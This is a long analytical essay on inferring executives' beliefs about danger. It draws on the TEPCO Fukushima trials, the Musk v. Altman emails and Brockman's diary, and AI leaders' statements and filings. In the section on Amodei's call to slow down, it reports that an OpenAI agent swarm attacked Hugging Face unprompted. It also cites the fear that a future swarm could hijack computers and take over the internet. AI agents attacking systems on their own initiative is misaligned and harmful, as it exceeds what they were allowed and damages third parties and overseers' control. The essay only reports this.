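Makoto Takao, a section chief in TEPCO's civil engineering survey group, and Sakai, the group's manager, testified in the criminal trial in 2018. *Interim Report on the TEPCO Fukushima Criminal Trial* (Kaido, 2018) presents Takao as someone who had tried to get tsunami protection built. The official responsible for TEPCO's internal accident inquiry testified, against his employer's interest, that building a sea wall had been feasible.

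The engineers had an interest too, because residents had accused them as well as their superiors. The Tokyo First Prosecution Review Commission, a panel of citizens, upheld the prosecutors' decision not to charge Takao and Sakai (*Summary of Resolution*, 2016). By 2018 they faced less legal risk, but they still had reputations to protect and, like John Dean, were recalling their warnings after things had gone wrong. The 2008 calculation and the dates of the briefings support their account that the problem reached management. Their evidence is much weaker on what Muto thought when he heard about it.

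The three executives said they had known of tsunami studies but did not manage daily operations and trusted those in charge of nuclear safety, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. This defence is plausible for Katsumata but poor for Takekuro and Muto, who ran the nuclear division and whose own tsunami specialists had wanted to act.

Takekuro also testified that "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". This suited his defence when he faced a possible five years in prison, but it fits what Muto had told him in August 2008 about the unclear parts of the forecast. Calling the risk uncertain also implies that he had not ruled it out.

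The court-appointed lawyers who prosecuted the case produced TEPCO emails and memos showing that staff had informed executives of the risk and advised countermeasures. Johnson and colleagues note that police and prosecutors had not used search warrants, ostensibly because TEPCO was cooperating, so there may have been more such documents. The lack of a message in which an executive admits to being afraid is therefore weak evidence that no executive was afraid.

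### The criminal trial

Professional prosecutors twice declined to charge the executives. Two panels, each of 11 randomly chosen citizens, overrode them, and in February 2016 the court-appointed lawyers charged Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto with professional negligence. The charge covered 44 hospital patients who died after the evacuation and 13 people injured in explosions at the plant.

The lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until protection was ready, not that it could have finished a sea wall before March 2011. The judges therefore asked whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami above 10 metres clearly enough to be obliged to stop the reactors. The High Court required a correspondingly clear warning because a shutdown is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity.

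Johnson and colleagues object that the District Court, which acquitted the men on 19 September 2019, arbitrarily treated a shutdown as the only way to prevent the accident. The objection is fair and shows how little the trial settled, since a less certain warning might have been enough to justify cheaper precautions. But the prosecuting lawyers chose to argue for a shutdown, so the judges were not solely responsible.

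On 18 January 2023 the High Court upheld the acquittals. The judges accepted that many experts had deliberated over the forecast and that nobody could simply overlook it. But they saw reason to doubt it because the forecasters had rated their confidence in this part of it as somewhat low in 2003, the Society of Civil Engineers had taken a different view of the trench, and other authorities had not adopted it in their disaster planning. Kaido claims, in slides for a public meeting in 2019 titled *The Truth Cannot Be Hidden*, that the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant did take measures based on the forecast.

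The High Court also found it understandable that Muto thought the calculation did not demand immediate action, and it was not satisfied that Takekuro had recognised a realistic possibility of such a tsunami. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously saw nothing unreasonable in these findings. Like the American appeals courts in the tobacco and Pinto cases, it did not reweigh the evidence. The acquittals of Muto and Takekuro became final on 11 March 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025). The case against Katsumata had already ended with his death.

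A historian could think it 70 per cent likely that Muto saw a real danger and still agree with the acquittal, because 70 per cent is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Legal scholars disagree about how close the case was. Johnson and colleagues think the evidence proved criminal negligence, while the criminal-law professor Masahide Maeda called the case borderline in *The Criminal Appeal over the TEPCO Nuclear Accident* (2023).

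### The shareholders' suit

In 2012 shareholders sued former directors on TEPCO's behalf, asking them to repay the company for the damage. The shareholders had to show that the directors had failed in their duties to TEPCO, not that they had committed a crime. On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court (2022) ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay 13.321 trillion yen, about $94 billion. It dismissed the claim against a fifth defendant.

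The judges thought the four executives should have taken the scientific evidence more seriously. According to Yamaguchi (2022), in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, the judges found that the executives had failed in their duty "despite knowing the risks of a serious accident in case of a major tsunami". This finding is about what the executives knew a large tsunami would do to the plant, and someone could know that while thinking such a tsunami very unlikely.

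On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award and dismissed the shareholders' claim, which had grown to 23.4 trillion yen. The judges held that the forecast was not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). They also found that the executives had felt no sense of urgency, according to IMPO's copy of the same Associated Press story. A Greens Japan (2025) statement protesting against the ruling quoted the judges as writing that the former managers should bear great social responsibility. The shareholders said they would appeal.

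| Ruling | Legal question | Forecast behind the figure | The executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, District Court, 2019 | Was the danger foreseeable enough to require a shutdown? | Lacked a "concrete foundation" | Knew a huge tsunami was possible; sufficient foreseeability not proven |
| Criminal, High Court, 2023 | Was the acquittal sound? | Deserved weight, but did not show a realistic possibility | Not shown to have recognised a realistic possibility |
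| Criminal, Supreme Court, 2025 | Was the High Court's reasoning unreasonable? | Accepted the High Court's view | Accepted the High Court's view |
| Shareholders, District Court, 2022 | Did the directors fail in their duty to TEPCO? | Should have led to action | Knew the risk and put off decisions |
| Shareholders, High Court, 2025 | Was the 2022 award justified? | Not "pressing data" | Felt no urgency; could not have foreseen the tsunami |

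### What the judges disagreed about

The two civil rulings had different outcomes, but both describe executives who were not alarmed; the courts disagreed about whether they should have been. The 2022 judges wrote that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) reported. The 2025 judges found that the executives had felt no urgency.

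Foreseeability concerns what someone in a given job could and should have anticipated from the available information, so an executive can be liable for a danger he sincerely dismissed. He might also escape liability for a disaster he privately feared, if the information was too weak to oblige anyone to act. The criminal charge in this case also presupposed that the men had recognised a realistic possibility, which is closer to belief. But "realistic" does not specify a probability. If Muto had put the chance of a flood in the next few years at 0.5 per cent, judges could still have disagreed about whether that was a realistic possibility.

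The criminal courts and the 2022 civil court could reach different results without disagreeing about what the executives believed, because a conviction required stronger proof and a reason to close the plant. That cannot explain why the High Court reversed the 2022 award, since it heard the same lawsuit. The two civil courts disagreed about how much a serious but disputed forecast required of directors. Judges had already disagreed over similar questions when evacuees sued the government. According to JAIF, high courts ruled against the government in three of four cases in which the forecast's reliability was a central issue, before the Supreme Court ruled for the government by three votes to one in 2022.

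Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, argued that the 2025 ruling would excuse any neglect, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis reliably. The criminal court, by contrast, had warned in 2019 that nobody could run a nuclear plant if operators had to prepare for every possible tsunami. Neither argument depends on what Muto believed. The evidence best fits the view that he doubted the forecast and did not think the danger was urgent, but it does not rule out that he took the forecast seriously and chose to delay.

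One Supreme Court justice, Koichi Kusano, suggested a charge that would have made this uncertainty matter less. He agreed with the acquittals but thought TEPCO had been obliged to report the calculation promptly. The government might then have ordered protection, though he warned that this was uncertain. If it had, all the reactors at risk might have been shut down by March 2011, because each had to pass an inspection at least every 13 months. The lawyers had not charged the executives with failing to report, so the courts could not rule on it. To prove that charge, the lawyers would have had to show that the men should have reported a calculation that put water nearly six metres deep over the site, but not what odds Muto or Takekuro gave the tsunami.

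## OpenAI's founders in the records of Musk v. Altman

In *Musk v. Altman*, a federal court in Oakland had to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise to run it as a charity, whereas the Japanese judges had to decide how executives had seen a danger. Elon Musk started OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman (then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator), the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. It was a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to benefit everyone by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most tasks. Musk left its board in February 2018, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024.

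The lawsuit made public messages that OpenAI's founders wrote to each other while deciding to build a technology that two of them had called a threat to humanity. They wrote much more about who would control AI than about how likely it was to cause a disaster.

### How the emails and the diary came out

Both sides have published the founders' messages, and each chose those that helped its case.

| When | What became public | Who chose it |
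|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Emails attached to court filings | Musk's lawyers |
| March and December 2024 | Emails and texts on OpenAI's website, some partly blacked out | OpenAI |
| 15 January 2026 | A few lines of Brockman's diary, in an order sending the case to trial | The judge, from what the lawyers had filed |
| 16 January 2026 | Longer extracts from the diary | OpenAI |
| From 29 April 2026 | Trial exhibits | Both sides, within the judge's rulings |

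Each side chose which messages to publish, and their choices partly correct each other. When Musk's lawyers quoted only part of a passage, OpenAI could publish the rest. But neither side had much reason to publish messages on subjects that were not in dispute.

The copies also differ in small ways. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about a commitment they had nearly made. OpenAI (2024) printed "even the non-solicit agreement" where the copy in the court file has "given the non-solicit agreement". The difference is unimportant, but anyone relying on a single phrase should check the exhibit.

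The trial opened on 27 April 2026 before a jury of nine. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day. The public could also listen live from 4 May, according to the court's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Law360 reported that in closing arguments on 14 May, OpenAI's counsel told jurors to ask themselves "Who's telling the truth?"

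The trial ended that month with a finding that Musk had sued too late. The finding didn't settle whether the founders had deceived him, so historians can't draw on it as they can on Judge Kessler's findings in the tobacco case. Some exhibits are in the record because they bear on when Musk knew enough to sue. In October 2022, for example, he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch".

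### "Not a trial on the safety risks"

Musk's surviving claims were fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). All four concerned money and promises. Before the jurors came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as reported in ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

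The judge had already limited the evidence on AI's dangers in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk's lawyers wanted to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. She let him testify that AI posed substantial risks and that companies had strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She barred his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic because he had supported it with other people's probabilities of human extinction, which Musk's side confirmed he did not adopt. The estimates on file in earlier cases were similar in that respect.

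Her order also excluded social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. They were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. These rulings were sensible for a case about a charity, but they left lawyers with little reason to search the founders' files for evidence that they feared AI, or to ask a founder on the stand what odds of disaster he had in mind in 2015. A Bloomberg Law columnist wrote in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive evidence even on the questions the trial was about.

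### Altman's post and his email to Musk

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. This ranks the threats but gives no odds, and someone could rank AI first because the outcome would be so bad while thinking it quite improbable.

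On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked, and said they would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

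Altman's public statements were more alarming than what he wrote to Musk, whereas in the tobacco files the private papers were the more alarming ones. He warned the public of extinction, but wrote to Musk about who should build advanced AI first. This doesn't show that the public warning was insincere, because Musk already feared AI and Altman had no need to repeat the danger to him.

The email states only one belief about the future, that nobody could stop AI, and Altman's proposal rested on it. He may well have believed it, but a person who wants to build something has a motive to think it inevitable. Musk was also the natural person to ask for money, and he disliked the idea of Google winning, so Altman would have had reason to send him the same email even if he thought the danger was small.

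The argument also works at almost any level of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that Altman put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if Google got there first and 15 per cent if a more careful laboratory did. Starting that laboratory would cut the risk by five percentage points. If he had put the chances at 2 and 1.5 per cent, it would still cut the risk by half a point. We can therefore learn from his email to Musk which of the two chances he claimed was larger, but not how large either was. The argument also depends on a second laboratory not making the race faster and more dangerous for everyone, a possibility he did not discuss in the email.

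Altman's later emails in 2015 are somewhat better evidence that he took the danger seriously. In June he wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested that he and Musk form a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and proposed that researchers' contracts refer to this rule. Binding rules restrict the person proposing them more than a warning does, so someone who wasn't worried would be less likely to offer them. But Altman made all these proposals to Musk, who had asked for a say in governance and was considering how much to give.

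In the June email, Altman also discussed when to release a letter calling for regulation, which he and Musk had talked about. He thought it best to wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it once it was out. A person can sincerely believe a warning and still time it to be most useful, so the letter would have been weak evidence of how worried he was.

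Questions about Altman's honesty came up repeatedly at the trial. In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". In sworn pretrial testimony, Sutskever said that most of the supporting material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so much of it was second-hand. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, also gave sworn pretrial testimony, and the judge allowed their answers about an article they co-wrote for The Economist. She did not allow OpenAI to tell jurors that a prominent law firm had investigated the dismissal.

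If the accusation is right, Altman's uncorroborated word deserves less weight, but we still wouldn't know whether he exaggerated the danger of AI or played it down. The accusation also concerns his conduct towards colleagues years after he wrote to Musk. It matters most for messages in which he told people what they wanted to hear, and his May 2015 email to Musk could be one of them.

### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded Sutskever, Altman and Brockman an email from Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Hassabis objected to their praise of open-sourcing AI, which means publishing it for anyone to use. He called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to a blog post setting out the argument.

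Sutskever answered within the hour, and his reply contains three kinds of statement. The first is a summary of the blog post, which he said was concerned with a "hard takeoff", meaning that AI improves so fast that nobody has time to react. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. The summary shows that he understood the argument, but he attributed it to the post and did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

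He then proposed that they become less open as they got closer to building AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The proposal is modest evidence that he took the argument seriously, but a laboratory might also want to keep its science to itself for commercial reasons.

He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So in private he explained OpenAI's openness at least partly as a way to attract researchers.

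Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. He could have been agreeing with the summary, the plan to become less open or the point about recruitment, and someone who thought the danger was remote could have agreed with all three. The reply is therefore very weak evidence of how much risk he saw, but it is good evidence on whether he knew that openness might not last, which was the question OpenAI cared about in court.

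The founders disclosed the policy but gave only their safety reason for it. In March 2016, Brockman asked Musk to approve an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, in which he said that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. The answer left out recruitment, the less flattering reason, which the founders kept private.

### Musk's percentages

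Musk is the only founder who gave numerical probabilities for future events in the released emails. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" increased every year, and that in two to three years it would maybe not pass 50 per cent but would probably pass 10 per cent. These figures estimate DeepMind's chance of success, though they could be misread as odds of catastrophe.

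Those are the odds that a competitor would succeed. To get his odds of a disaster, we would also need to know how likely Musk thought one was if DeepMind did succeed. If he thought it was 5 per cent likely, his figures of 10 and 50 per cent would imply a chance of disaster between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent. If he thought it was 50 per cent likely, they would imply a chance between 5 and 25 per cent. He stated neither of these assumed likelihoods.

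He also wrote in the same email that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". If he followed that rule, the percentages were higher than what he believed. They were meant to create urgency, and the rest of the email is about hiring the best people and achieving something significant within six to nine months.

In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI that its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources was "0%. Not 1%". Altman asked to meet to discuss raising the percentage. Musk was arguing about funding, and his distinction between 0 and 1 per cent was probably for emphasis.

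The fear Musk described about DeepMind was mostly that one company or one man would be in control. On 22 February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may also have feared that AI itself would harm people, but he did not write that.

Musk's November 2015 email to Altman is more direct. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", and he offered his time at the expense of his other companies. Altman had not asked him to prove his sincerity. In April 2016, Musk told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that OpenAI wanted to develop safe AGI and "hopefully" was not paving the road to hell with good intentions. He was asking to buy a supercomputer, and the remark did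 not help his request. These two remarks are better evidence of worry than the percentages are, though neither implies any particular odds.

Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026) and that he had had "extreme concerns" for a long time. He was testifying in his own lawsuit, where a greater danger would make the broken promise look worse. The 2015 email is independent evidence that he was worried at the time. He also traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who he said had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, though this is Musk's account and not a record of what Page said.

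In February 2023 Altman asked Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public, and Musk texted back that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to pretrial documents reported by Fortune (2026). OpenAI says Musk started xAI, a competing AI company, the next month. The judge remarked to lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same space. Starting xAI does not show that he had stopped believing in the danger, because he could have reasoned, as Altman did in 2015, that if others will build AI regardless, there is a reason to build it first.

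### Dictatorship and "everyone dies"

Sutskever and Brockman wrote most frankly to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, when the four were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to lead. They warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis or anyone else.

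They also admitted that, because it seemed so hubristic, they "have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. People rarely invent such an admission, and this one suggests that in the summer of 2017 they may have had no settled view of how dangerous success would be. But they were writing about who would control AGI, and might have thought harder about accidents.

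Two months earlier, in a July email asking Musk for hardware and staff, Sutskever had written that in as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm. If he sincerely expected that, it is odd that he and Brockman had not seriously considered what would follow. Either the forecast was partly a pitch to a donor, or they believed it without thinking through its consequences, as people often do. The September email is the better guide to their state of mind because they were asking for nothing that depended on AGI being near.

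Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had said, in a "hair-raising" conversation, that maybe he should pass control of AGI to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). OpenAI had already given that account in January, so both versions come from the same side of the case. The 2017 email from Musk's colleagues confirms that they feared his control, but it does not mention his children.

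In the released emails, Musk wrote on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google. Brockman replied that night with a plan for expansion. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed what OpenAI must do to keep it. One item was to put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He added that OpenAI needed to "communicate" that it was not willing to destroy the world in a race.

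In the email, the sentence gives a reason for a policy, and it is a conditional that anyone could accept, however unlikely they thought it was that AI would kill everyone. Quoted alone, it makes him sound as if he expected that outcome. The heading and the word "communicate" show that he was thinking of OpenAI's reputation. He was also trying to keep a donor who cared about safety. Earlier in the email he wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he meant this, he thought the danger was real but manageable, at least for OpenAI.

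Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who was his link to OpenAI and later joined its board, came closest to giving odds of a bad outcome. In February 2018 she texted Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She was urging Musk to act, so she had a reason to make the danger sound large. She did not explain what would make the future bad. Musk answered that he doubted he could meaningfully slow Hassabis down.

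### What Brockman's diary shows

Brockman kept electronic notes of meetings and of his own thoughts. Musk's lawyers obtained them through discovery, and unlike Kurt Riezler, Brockman was alive to answer questions about them. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes entries from August, September and November 2017, and the November entry became Exhibit 161. An unsigned article on SOURCE // NEWS, a weak source, dates the entries cited at trial to between 2015 and 2023.

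The November entry is strong evidence of what Brockman wanted. After a breakfast with Sutskever he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Later he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

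The dispute was over a passage in which Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. In words reproduced by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, she wrote that Brockman "cannot say that [he is] committed to the non-profit" because that would be "a lie", and that a reader could take the notes to suggest an intention to deceive. Her quotation left out the condition about the next three months. She was deciding only whether a jury could read the notes in Musk's favour, so she did not need to choose the best reading.

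The line had changed further by the time the press repeated it. Brockman wrote that a promise to keep the nonprofit would turn out to have been a lie if they soon broke it, but The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly states that he called the nonprofit mission "a lie".

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI argued from the longer extracts that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit on his terms. It said they did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said that the mission had always been his first goal (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). But the judge's order lists him and Altman among those who gave assurances about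 the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018.

Brockman's January 2018 email helps to show how both could be true. The first item on his list for keeping the moral high ground was "Try our best to remain a non-profit." This was an assurance but not quite a commitment. It fits the diary, where he had worked out what he could say without lying. Musk would have had to know what was in the diary to notice how little the assurance promised. The next item on the list includes the words "Everyone dies." Since Brockman chose his words to Musk about the nonprofit carefully, he may have done the same with his words about safety.

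Musk's lawyer also used the diary to argue that Brockman wanted to get rich. Local News Matters reports that he showed jurors entries from August 2017 in which Brockman weighed the for-profit path against the nonprofit one, and The Next Web reports that Brockman wrote of aspiring to $1 billion. This is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money but weak evidence that he thought little of the danger, because a person can want a fortune and fear the technology that would bring it. Wanting a fortune did give him a reason to underrate the danger, though, which matters when interpreting his optimism about solving safety.

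### What the diary leaves out

The extracts that OpenAI published contain no estimate of the danger from AI. The closest they come is in notes of a September 2017 call, where Sutskever suggests "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" as one possible wording of a new company's mission. "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The suggestion shows that he thought of OpenAI's work in those terms, but not how large he thought the risk was.

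In the November entry, Brockman tried to infer Musk's beliefs from his conduct. Zilis had told him that Musk would not put his personal money into the nonprofit or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question was reasonable, but as with any inference from conduct, other explanations are possible. Musk may have believed this and still cared more about Mars, or he may have wanted control before contributing money.

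The diary entries made public don't mention danger, but this is only weak evidence that Brockman was unworried. Both sides had some reason to quote a frightened entry, since Musk could have used it to show that OpenAI had put profit before safety, and OpenAI could have used it to show that Brockman cared about the mission. But the judge had discouraged the subject. If a lawyer would have made such an entry public one time in four, then under the invented figures used earlier for a diary entry describing fear, the lack of one would lower the probability that Brockman was worried only from 50 to 48 per cent.

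Most of the diary was under seal in January 2026, and the rule about publishing exhibits covered only those the judge admitted, so any entries that neither side offered stayed private. Even the extracts on OpenAI's website have gaps marked with dots, and OpenAI's commentary below them quotes lines from the November entry that the extracts omit.

Some of the emails are still redacted in OpenAI's copies. Two redactions hide parts of Musk's message about DeepMind's chances, and another hides a passage in Brockman's plan just before the "Moral high ground" heading. The hidden text could be about danger or personnel. In one case, the trial revealed the missing word. OpenAI's 2024 copy of Musk's December 2018 email reads "humanity's future is in the hands of" followed by a redaction, and the trial exhibit shows the word "Demis" there.

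Drafts can matter as much as redactions. In October 2022 Altman asked Zilis to look over his reply to Musk's "bait and switch" text. The draft defended OpenAI's capped-profit structure partly because it let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". The message Altman sent, as The Verge quotes it, does not include that clause. He may have cut it to be brief, or because he or Zilis thought it would not persuade Musk.

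## What AI company leaders say, write and leave unrecorded today

Altman's draft reply to Musk became public only because Musk sued. Outside that lawsuit, historians have few private papers from the people who run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They work mostly from essays, interviews, testimony, legal filings and the recollections of staff. In nearly all of these, the speaker wanted something from the audience, such as money, recruits or a change in the law.

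### Odds that change in the retelling

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025 he said there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". By October 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) was describing 10 to 25 per cent as his probability "that AI destroys humanity". A catastrophe for civilisation could leave most people alive, so Amodei could believe his own statements without believing Nolan's version. Writers who repeated Kennedy's odds of war changed the meaning of his estimate in the same way.

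In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei seemed to reject the idea of a single number. He wrote that he had long thought it wrong to imagine AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and the right choices could make it very small. This is compatible with his earlier figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he put the risk at 5 per cent if the industry is careful and 45 per cent if it is careless, and thought each equally likely. His overall figure would be 25 per cent, but it would mostly reflect his opinion of other people's behaviour and would be little guide to how dangerous he thinks Anthropic's own models are.

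Four nonprofits have now used such statements in court. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI companies of Musk's rocket firm SpaceX, which owns xAI. They want a California court to stop the development of more advanced models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the leaders' warnings as proof that the companies know the danger.

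The lawyers had reason to choose the most alarming lines, and they quote some out of context. They write that Altman "prep[s] for survival" because of the risk of AI attacking people. In the 2016 New Yorker profile they cite, he named a lethal synthetic virus first, then AI and nuclear war as the other popular scenarios. They also quote his 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which makes the remark sound more like a joke for a conference audience than an estimate.

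The lawyers found less on the leaders of Google DeepMind and Meta. They cite a 2025 DeepMind paper which accepted that AI as capable as humans could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, co-wrote it, but Hassabis did not, so the paper is weak evidence of what he thinks. They also quote a statement in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether humanity keeps control of it, but gives no odds.

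### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website. He gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which AI improves: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

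Amodei's worry is better evidence of belief than a general warning because readers will be able to check it by September 2027, so he risked looking foolish. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, so if none happens he can still say the danger was real.

Amodei asked both governments and rival companies to act. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whatever others did, but the slowdown depended on the whole industry agreeing to it. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He would lose little if everyone accepted the slowdown proposal and nothing if they refused, so it is weak evidence of how worried he is.

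Altman and Musk responded within days. Altman agreed, promised to admit evaluators too, and said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That last remark may prove the most useful to historians, because such conversations should have left records. OpenAI's messages and minutes from August and September 2026 would show whether they took place and what people feared.

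Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Amodei had asked for slower improvement, so they disagreed on the remedy, and Musk's three words are very weak evidence of how much danger he saw.

### What the Senate asked

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

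Nobody asked him how likely he thought it was. He had a reason to be vague, since he was asking Congress to regulate AI but did not want it to stop OpenAI. But the senator had also offered him an easier question, so his first answer is poor evidence that he was hiding anything. Like the tobacco executives who were asked whether nicotine was addictive, he could answer truthfully without revealing what he expected.

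Amodei was more specific when he testified that July, telling senators that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He was also asking for regulation, which a frightening forecast helps to justify. Altman and Amodei both briefed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, but briefers there don't swear an oath, so a false answer carries no penalty for perjury.

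### Anthropic's list of risks

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a document describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the list of risks takes up nearly a third of the 335 pages. It includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little about the dangers to people other than investors.

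The warning is probably only weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders privately feared a catastrophe. The State of AI, a website of uncertain reputation, argued before the filing that talk of extinction had no consequences for Anthropic until it had to appear in a document that directors sign. But the law mostly punishes a company for leaving out or minimising a danger, and seldom for describing one too gloomily. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Suppose lawyers would include such a warning for 95 per cent of companies whose leaders feared a catastrophe and, because the subject had received so much attention, for 90 per cent of those whose leaders did not. The warning would then raise a historian's probability that the leaders were afraid only from 50 to 51 per cent. By the same reasoning, a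 reassuring sentence in a prospectus would be stronger evidence than a frightening one, since the company could be sued over it.

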